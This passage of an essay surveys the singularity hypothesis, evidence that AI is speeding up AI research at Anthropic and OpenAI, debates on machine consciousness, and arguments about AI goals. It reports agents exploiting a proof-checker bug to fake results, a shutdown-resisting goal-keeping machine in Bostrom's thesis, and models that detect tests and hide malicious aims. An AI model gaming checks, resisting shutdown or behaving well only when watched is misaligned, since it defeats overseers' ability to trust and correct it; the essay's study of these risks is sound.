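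The growth equations show why a small lead might start to matter. If two projects both follow *I* = 1/(1 − *t*) but the second starts 0.1 time units later, the leader is 1.2 times as capable at *t* = 0.5, twice as capable at *t* = 0.9, and 11 times as capable at *t* = 0.99. Under exponential growth, the same delay would keep the ratio constant at about 1.1. To stop the ratio from growing, Hanson's leaks would have to shorten the delay as growth sped up, and a company could make that difficult by keeping its best model for internal use.

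### Thorstad's objections

A journal published 26 contributions on Chalmers's article. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad later did so in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), which argues that the hypothesis relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will *quickly* become *orders of magnitude* more intelligent than the average human. This claim is stronger than Chalmers's conclusion.

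Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the hypothesis's supporters, because accelerating growth rarely lasts long in any field. He also expects the slowest part of the process to hold back the rest, and physical limits to constrain chips and energy. His two other main objections are that good ideas become harder to find and that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it.

The usual evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping it going takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that training more human researchers takes years and costs a lot, whereas a company could probably run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers off other work.

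Bloom's figures also support Thorstad less than they seem to. Over roughly forty years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, while the number of researchers doubled about four times, which implies an *r* of about 5. Discoveries became much harder, but each doubling of effort still produced several doublings of performance. No explosion followed because chips do not design their successors unaided. Still, the claim that ideas get harder to find cannot refute the hypothesis without an estimate of how much harder they get.

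Thorstad supports the last objection with tasks such as chess, where exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains. The gains look linear partly because chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much, and a player rated 800 points above should score about 100 times as much. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument would almost certainly fail on some scales of intelligence, perhaps including a logarithmic one. It is more useful to ask what an AI can do at each stage, which neither ratings nor raw computing power fully measures.

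Thorstad has good reason to reject hyperbolic growth without limit, and Genewein and colleagues agree that growth in natural systems usually slows long before it reaches a singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. But a brief acceleration could matter a great deal. Two years at ten times the present pace would produce twenty years' worth of progress at today's rate, even if growth then levelled off.

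### Four ways from AGI to superintelligence

An intelligence explosion is only one possible route. Genewein and colleagues describe four, which could run in parallel and strengthen one another:

- Developers could keep *scaling* compute, models and data. If each AGI were no more intelligent than a person, millions of fast copies might still outperform large groups of experts and so count as a superintelligence.
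- Researchers could find a *new paradigm*, such as a different network design or kind of hardware. This is the hardest route to forecast.
- *Collectives of agents* could achieve what no single agent can. An AI chief executive might communicate directly with every worker, for example, and so need fewer layers of management.
- AI could improve AI through *recursive improvement*. Besides writing better code, it could produce better training data, as AlphaZero did by playing itself, or divide up work more efficiently and use the savings to grow.

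Recursive improvement is the route with no historical record from which to fit a forecast. Genewein and colleagues think it might explode, fizzle out quickly or do anything in between. They list seven frictions that could slow one or more of the routes:

| Friction | What could go wrong | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data runs out | Simulations and AI-generated data |
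| Resources | Money, chips or energy cannot keep up | Revenue from AI and greater efficiency |
| Paradigm | Neural networks trained in today's way cannot reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | More and better artificial researchers |
| Abstraction | AI recombines human concepts but cannot form new ones | Learning from direct contact with the world |
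| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability beyond the human level | Automated tests and open-ended scientific problems |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

The evaluation problem is particularly serious for recursive improvement, because a system can keep only the changes it recognises as improvements. In a 2026 case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on unsolved problems.

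Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The researchers thought that giving agents this power might have contained the cheating. Unless cheating can be reliably stopped, a self-improving AI could keep raising its test scores without becoming any more intelligent.

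## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI can do a larger *share* of AI research, make researchers *faster*, or cause a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which each better model brings the next improvement sooner. People often confuse these three effects.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, including 40 hours of programming. If AI does 80% of the programming, it saves 32 hours, but checking its code takes 8. The project now takes 76 hours, so the research is only about 1.3 times as fast. If research with the next model is also 1.3 times as fast as it was without AI, it stays faster but does not keep accelerating. By late 2026 there was strong evidence that AI was doing a larger share of the work, fairly good evidence that research had sped up, and little direct evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

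### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code accepted into the company's shared software in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who argues that the Singularity has begun, told an IMF audience in October that the company's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in its first four years (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*).

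More code does not mean proportionally more progress, because when code is easier to produce, people use it for less valuable purposes. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code per contributor. Thomas Kwa later argued in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this rise implies coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large effect but could be much smaller than eightfold.

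Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more than programming. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, which may be lenient. The index measures who does the work, so it does not show how much sooner the work gets done.

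In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

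An independent test found a similar gap between doing tasks and doing research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The test covered only two papers, and developers have since released stronger models, but it suggests that agents can do most of the engineering in a research project and still show poor scientific judgement.

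### Why researchers' own estimates are weak evidence

People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Afterwards, they believed that AI had cut their completion time by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

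The AI tools of early 2025 are now very old, and METR has had trouble repeating the experiment. In a February update, METR (2026) explained that its newer trial was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably some of the most active AI users, so its estimate of the speedup was probably too low. Surveys avoid that problem but rely on workers' own estimates. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey in which 349 technical workers reported a median 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, though METR gives reasons to doubt that the true gain was so large.

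Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to assess the risks of automated research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed that assessment and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

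### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR then got much better data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal records and conducted about 15 interviews. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and staff numbers, and measures of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. METR published its findings on 5 November. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

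The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR found that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement was more cautious. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

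According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which reports Anthropic's tests of that model, gave a speed-up factor of 1.7. The earlier card for Opus 5.5 had estimated at least 1.5. Neither card reported a clear doubling. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the public could not use.

Staff reported much larger gains for themselves. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would not progress 12 times as fast. If half of a 100-day project is spent waiting for experiments, making the other half 12 times faster shortens the project to about 54 days,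 a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

METR found no major bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, it was not confident in this conclusion and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more. Staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance, with few fully autonomous contributions so far.

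### What Anthropic removed, and how people responded

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say that they depended on hidden material. It acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence they had seen.

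Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods, but it does not obviously justify hiding every measure of their combined effect.

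Others reacted more sharply. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The blogger Zvi, who quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that so many people, including METR's team, had not expected the result. He wanted Congress to subpoena the full report.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

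A company can speed up for several reasons at once. After Anthropic's scores jumped earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, listed four possibilities in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*:

- Anthropic had been behind its competitors and was catching up.
- It had used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it could not keep increasing at that rate.
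- Its models were learning general skills for acting as agents, so their scores on many tests rose together.
- AI was making its researchers much more productive.

At the time, Todd did not think the last explanation was right. METR's data are now strong evidence that the second does not explain the whole acceleration, but they do not rule out the others. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

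New training methods can also make AI progress accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. Developing those models did not require AI to do the research, although AI may have helped developers improve them.

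The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their finding seems to conflict with METR's, but both could be partly right, because spending buys experiments, staff and data as well as larger training runs. AI's contribution is therefore much less certain than the acceleration itself.

Another weakness of the index is that it relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR found in March that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written software changes that passed the automated tests in a popular benchmark. A model can improve rapidly on such tests without improving as fast at research. METR's assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that the relevant abilities are getting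 harder to measure.

### Sixteen minutes of reliable work

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks. They often use METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such estimates with records of real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, he puts the time horizon at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Forecasts based on benchmarks were 41 times too high for Google and 33 times for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular subject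 may be up to ten times faster. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

These short horizons are consistent with METR's finding, because an unreliable assistant can still save time. Suppose AI succeeds at half of the tasks that take a researcher an hour, and the researcher needs five minutes to check each attempt. The average task then takes 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 minutes, so the researcher works 1.7 times as fast. But this saving requires a researcher to check the results and redo the failures. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against imminent full automation than against a speed-up that has already happened.

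### A forecast that moved by more than a year

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave METR's report much more weight. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive, meaning roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By 10 November all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development.

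They interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The arithmetic is simple: the pace had risen by 0.9 times its old level, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. They then compared several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of automated work | Late 2027 |
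| Extend staff's estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of the methods rely on Anthropic's own figures, so they are less independent than they look. The full model is particularly sensitive to METR's estimate. Adding the assumption that AI had sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May pushed the forecast later, because growth since then would have been slower than in most of the model's other runs.

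Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The surprise may mean that the model was wrong, that METR's estimate was too high, or both. If METR would report this speed-up 70% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it was not, then someone who had thought it 4% likely should raise that to about 23% after seeing METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues had other reasons to distrust their old model but had not established what was wrong with it.

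Other forecasts differ. In February, Kwa's simplified version of the group's model had predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. The September paper by Chan and colleagues on a possible intelligence explosion was more tentative than the November forecast. According to Exame, the paper suggested that AI might automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

### Measuring a self-sustaining loop

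Some new companies, including Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop, are built around AI that improves AI. Established companies have a large advantage here because they already have strong unreleased models and enough chips to run them at enormous scale. A start-up would probably need a method that gets much more research out of the same computation.

Outsiders would need to measure the same thing. If a company's progress doubles while it adds chips and staff, the extra spending may be the cause. Even a doubling that comes entirely from AI could be a one-time increase to a new steady pace. For the loop to sustain itself, AI's contribution to research has to grow faster than new discoveries get harder. A paper that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham summarised for METR in July models whether these feedback effects could be strong enough.

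OpenAI has proposed *perplexity* as a public measure. In November it published the perplexity of its pretrained models over time and asked other companies to do the same, according to Zvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7. If the test text is kept secret, companies can't easily improve their results by training on particular puzzles, but the measure ignores everything developers add after pretraining. Perplexity also falls when a company uses more computation, so a drop would not by itself identify a loop.

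A better test would hold chips and human staff constant, or correct for their growth, and time each halving of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If successive halvings took eight, six and four months, AI progress would be speeding up further progress. If each took eight months, the pace would be steady. If they took eight, ten and thirteen months, research would be getting harder faster than AI was improving at it. The company could also give some teams an older model to find out how much of any change came from AI. METR saw Anthropic's records of efficiency, computing and staff numbers, which are most of the data needed for the first part of this test, but the published report does not include enough of them for anyone else to do the calculation.

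## What kind of minds would these machines be?

A company can measure how fast its AI does research without deciding whether the AI understands, feels or wants anything. But people who hope to live on as software need to know whether software can be conscious, and anyone who gives a machine power needs to know how the machine will use it. Researchers often disagree about these questions even when they agree about the technology.

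### Does a program understand what it says?

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could infer that he did not eat the hamburger, a fact the story leaves out. Some AI researchers claimed that the programs literally understood the stories.

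In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) uses a thought experiment, the Chinese room, to argue that running a program is not enough to understand a language. He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to match the symbols by shape and pass other symbols back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running the rulebook as a program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either. In his terms, it has syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, but no semantics, the symbols' meaning.

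Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He thought understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, much as photosynthesis depends on chemistry. Martians made of different stuff might have those powers too, but a program alone could not supply them.

The most common objection is the *systems reply*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* attributes to Ray Kurzweil among many others. It holds that the man is only a processor, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system but still would not understand Chinese.

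That answer assumes that a person has access to everything his brain does. Jack Copeland points out that parts of the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most players could not write them down. David Cole adds that if someone asked the room in Chinese what it had for breakfast, the reply would not describe Searle's breakfast. If anyone understands the conversation, it is a second mind with its own beliefs, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not settle whether anyone understands it.

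Supporters of the *robot reply*, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, concede that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is. They propose giving the computer cameras and arms so that it can connect the word with the thing. Searle replied that the cameras' signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols.

The thought experiment also makes it easy to imagine a fairly small rulebook. A language model with 70 billion parameters, the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla, needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second would take more than 4,000 years. Intuitions about a man shuffling paper may be a poor guide to a process of that size, although Searle could reply that the process would still lack meaning however fast it ran.

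Geoffrey Hinton thinks language models do understand. On the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2023, he made much the same argument about prediction as Ilya Sutskever. His example was a puzzle he had given GPT-4. Some rooms in a house are white, some blue and some yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants all the rooms to be white in two years' time. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones to fade.

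Yann LeCun denies that current language models are intelligent. According to The Decoder, he cites a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget that defines intelligence as what you do when you don't know. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021 because they combine words according to statistics, without reference to meaning.

LeCun's objection is very different from Searle's. LeCun wants to build a machine with a better model of the world, and he could change his mind about language models if they handled unfamiliar problems well enough. Searle's argument applies to every program, including LeCun's, however well it performs. Evidence such as the Othello network's internal model of the board therefore supports Hinton against Bender but doesn't weaken Searle's argument. In his later work Searle restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness,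 which is probably what the disagreement was about from the start.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A being is conscious, in the sense philosophers usually mean, if there is something it is like to be that being. *Functionalists* think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. *Biological* theorists think only living things can have it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, supports functionalism with this argument:

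1. A tiny device learns how one of your neurons responds to its inputs, then takes its place. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so your behaviour does not change.
2. More devices do the same until your whole brain is artificial. You say throughout that you are conscious.
3. Your consciousness must have disappeared suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.
4. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron made all the difference. Suppose the devices had replaced that neuron in ten smaller parts. Either your consciousness would have faded over several of them, or one minute part would have switched it off, which is very hard to believe.
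5. If it faded, there was a time when you saw only in black and white, for example, while sincerely describing bright colours. You would have been reasoning normally but completely wrong about your own experience, which is also hard to believe.
6. So your consciousness most probably stayed, and a good enough computer copy of a brain would be conscious.

Biological theorists often object that a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Chalmers replies that a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on organisation. He argues that consciousness, unlike wetness, also depends only on organisation.

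In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen considers this the best argument that consciousness does not depend on particular materials, but thinks it can be resisted. Step 5 seems the weakest point. Someone who rejects functionalism already believes that the finished copy would wrongly claim to be conscious, so they have little reason to be shocked by a half-finished copy that is partly wrong.

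Chalmers also assumes that a computer can reproduce what a neuron does. The physicist Roger Penrose rejects this, starting from Gödel's proof that consistent rules for arithmetic leave some truths unprovable. He argues that mathematicians can still see that such statements are true, so their understanding cannot come from following rules, as a computer does. Critics usually reply that mathematicians can see this only if they know the rules are consistent. It would be hard to check this for any rules a human brain might follow.

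The neuroscientist Anil Seth has a more practical objection. Alex O'Connor's interview with him, *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, gives the example of neurons that interact with the body's metabolism. A device that copied only their electrical signals would leave out this interaction, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism too. This makes step 1 much harder in practice, but Chalmers can answer that the devices should copy whatever matters.

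In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to life. If so, engineers could build them into a non-living machine.

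Even a conscious copy might not be the same person. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves the original Dave unharmed and creates a digital Dave. We would naturally say that the biological Dave keeps his house and friends and the digital one is a copy. But if the digital Dave is only a copy when the original survives, it is hard to see why destroying the original would turn him into Dave. Chalmers is inclined to be optimistic about this but says he would hesitate before having the operation.

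### Looking for signs of consciousness in a language model

Asking a language model whether it is conscious is not much help, because it has learned from the writings of conscious people. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, proposed looking at how a system works instead. They listed what consciousness requires under several scientific theories, which gave them 14 *indicators*. The more indicators a system has, the more seriously people should take the possibility that it is conscious. They did not think any system of the time was a strong candidate. Chalmers joined the group for a second paper in 2026.

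Several of the indicators come from *global workspace theory*. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that work without awareness, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, hold in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that being conscious of something is simply having it in this workspace.

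In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported that something similar had developed in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training, although nobody had designed it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the things the model was ready to talk about. For each word, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to say it, either now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. They could then read the model's activity as a short list of unspoken words. These patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer, but they do much more than prepare speech:

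- **Silent reasoning.** When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, "9" and then "7" appeared among the unspoken words.
- **Flexible use.** The model was reading a Spanish passage when the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". It then said the passage was in French and gave the country's old currency as the franc. Yet it went on writing in Spanish, which is apparently an automatic skill that does not use the workspace.
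- **Self-control.** A passage about croissants and an iron tower implied France without naming it. When the researchers removed the pattern for "France" from the early workspace layers, the model could still name the country when asked to. When told to avoid naming it, the model failed about five times as often as before.

These experiments are stronger evidence than anything a model says about itself, because the researchers changed its internal activity and predicted what would happen. But the resemblance to a brain is incomplete. The model has no obviously separate specialised processors, one of the features Butlin and colleagues look for. In the brain, loops of activity keep a thought going, whereas a language model passes information through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache also point out that Claude has no body and forms no lasting memories of its conversations.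 They are not entirely neutral judges, since their own theory inspired the work and Anthropic invited their comments, according to the company's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

Neither the indicators nor the workspace can show that Claude has subjective experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question to disappear once science has explained how conscious information is processed. A critic could use the same data to argue that workspace theory must be wrong, because Claude has a workspace and obviously feels nothing.

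The blog post *Exorcising the Ghost in the Machine* objects that indicators of consciousness written in computational terms will tend to favour computers. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that functionalism is true, meaning that running the right computations is enough for consciousness. A system with every indicator could persuade you that it runs the right computations, but your confidence that it is conscious should not rise above 50% unless something also makes you more confident in functionalism.

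### Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

A chess program plays to win whether or not it feels anything, so people can ask what goals a machine would have without settling whether it is conscious. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that, in principle, how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. One of his examples is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

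Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A planner can use these skills for any goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, using Marcus Hutter's ideal agent AIXI as an example. If AIXI were rewarded for counting sand, it would pursue that goal as intelligently as any other.

Some philosophers think that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom can accept this, because a machine might lack that kind of rationality and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. He also allows exceptions. A very simple system could not store very complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

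The thesis concerns which minds are possible. It does not imply that dangerous ones are likely, or that engineers can easily give a machine the goal they choose. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is closer to a prediction. It holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even without any fear of death, because it could calculate more digits if it kept running. It would also have a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would calculate fewer digits.

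### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In 2010 Ben Goertzel challenged the conclusion that people at the Singularity Institute drew from such arguments. His post, which IEET, a technology-ethics institute, republished, used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that building advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He found four premises behind it:

| Premise | Goertzel's answer | What current models can show |
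|---|---|---|
| A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans | Plausible, though great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings | Very little, since developers do not choose minds at random |
| Human values are so fragile that an AGI with roughly human values would soon lose them | Doubtful, since human values have changed throughout history and seem robust | Whether values from training hold up in new situations |
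| Once AGI reaches a certain level, it will quite likely improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff") | Possible, but very unlikely before AGI is obviously as capable as a highly intelligent person | Whether AI is speeding up AI research, and by how much |
| A hard takeoff without a provably friendly design would very probably be fatal | Nobody knows, and experiments with early AGIs should help | Almost nothing, since no model has gone through one |

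Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. He was more worried about malicious people using early AGIs, and he thought advanced AI might be the best protection against other dangerous technologies. He doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. People cannot turn "be good to humans" into a precise formula, and the only provably safe design he could suggest would need far too much computing power. He wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, robot maids and video game characters, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and then decide together whether to continue.

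Developers have since done something like this with language models, and the results partly support both sides. Gurnee and colleagues studied one model trained to exploit the biases of its reward system and another trained to write malicious code. In the second model, the lens revealed words such as "secretly" and "trick". Training can evidently give similar systems different aims, as the orthogonality thesis would predict, although these aims cover only a tiny part of the range Bostrom had in mind.

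In other tests, the workspace contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had detected the test. Removing those patterns sometimes revealed malicious behaviour. This is a serious problem for Goertzel's plan, because an artificial toddler that behaves well in the laboratory may do so only because it detects that it is being tested. But the lens gives researchers a way to notice this, which they could not have had without a real system to study.

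Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and the improvement largely disappeared when they removed the corresponding patterns. So developers can shape a model's values to some extent. Nobody has tested whether such values would survive many rounds of self-improvement, the situation that worried the Singularity Institute.

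Goertzel named Bostrom among the experts who did not accept the Scary Idea. Five years later, Goertzel's *Superintelligence* (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book of the same name, which argued for heavy regulation of advanced AI.

### Successors, partners, tools or threats

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected intelligent robots to inherit human culture and eventually outgrow us, as children outgrow their parents. Richard Sutton also expects AI to succeed humanity. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: humanity has no single authority that could prevent it, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose to see such machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

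Even if all four of Sutton's reasons are correct, they show only that succession is likely. Whether it would be good depends on what the successors are like. Humanity might leave the world to machines that experience nothing, if Seth is right about consciousness, or that care only about something as trivial as sand, if the orthogonality thesis is right.

Kurzweil hopes that people will merge with machines and go beyond the limits of their bodies and brains. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman have also said that people will eventually need to merge with machines, which they see as the only hope of controlling superintelligent ones. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel and Muehlhauser, of the Singularity Institute, agreed that merging with technology could enhance people.

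Merging with machines would give people some of the machines' abilities, but it might not keep people in control for long. Neurons are very slow compared with computer chips, so the biological part of a merged mind would slow down the rest. Chalmers thinks people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to keep up. Merging would then amount to gradual uploading, and its value would depend on whether the person survives it.

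LeCun expects AI to remain a tool that people control. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence itself, so a machine would lack that urge unless someone built it in.

This is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Eliezer Yudkowsky uses to reach the opposite conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that developers train AI systems without choosing their goals directly. Evolution favoured people who had more children, but the people it produced invented contraception. Training might likewise produce a machine that behaves as intended at first and then pursues something else once it has more options. It could harm people without hating them, because they were in its way or because it wanted the resources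 they live on.

LeCun's point about domination is a good answer to the fear of vengeful robots seen in films, but not to Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, which resists being switched off without any urge to dominate. LeCun would reply that engineers can add objectives that forbid such behaviour. Yudkowsky doubts that they can make those objectives hold in a mind far more intelligent than their own. The dispute is therefore largely about engineering. Experiments on current models can at least test early versions of LeCun's safeguards, but no experiment could decide whether Sutton is right to welcome machine successors.

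### When a view of mind guides the choice of path

Whether an emulation would be conscious matters most to people who want emulation for personal survival. If Searle or Seth is right, a running copy of a brain might behave exactly like the original person without experiencing anything, and that person would have died. But someone who wants emulations only as workers, like the ones in Robin Hanson's forecasts, can ignore this, because an unconscious emulation would do the same work. Another attraction of emulation, according to Bostrom, is that a machine copied from a person might inherit human motives, though he warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

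Other researchers' views about intelligence have also guided their work. Sutton's emphasis on goals fits his work on reinforcement learning, and LeCun's emphasis on common sense fits his work on world models. Yudkowsky switched from trying to build AGI to trying to make it safe because he feared it might have the wrong goals.

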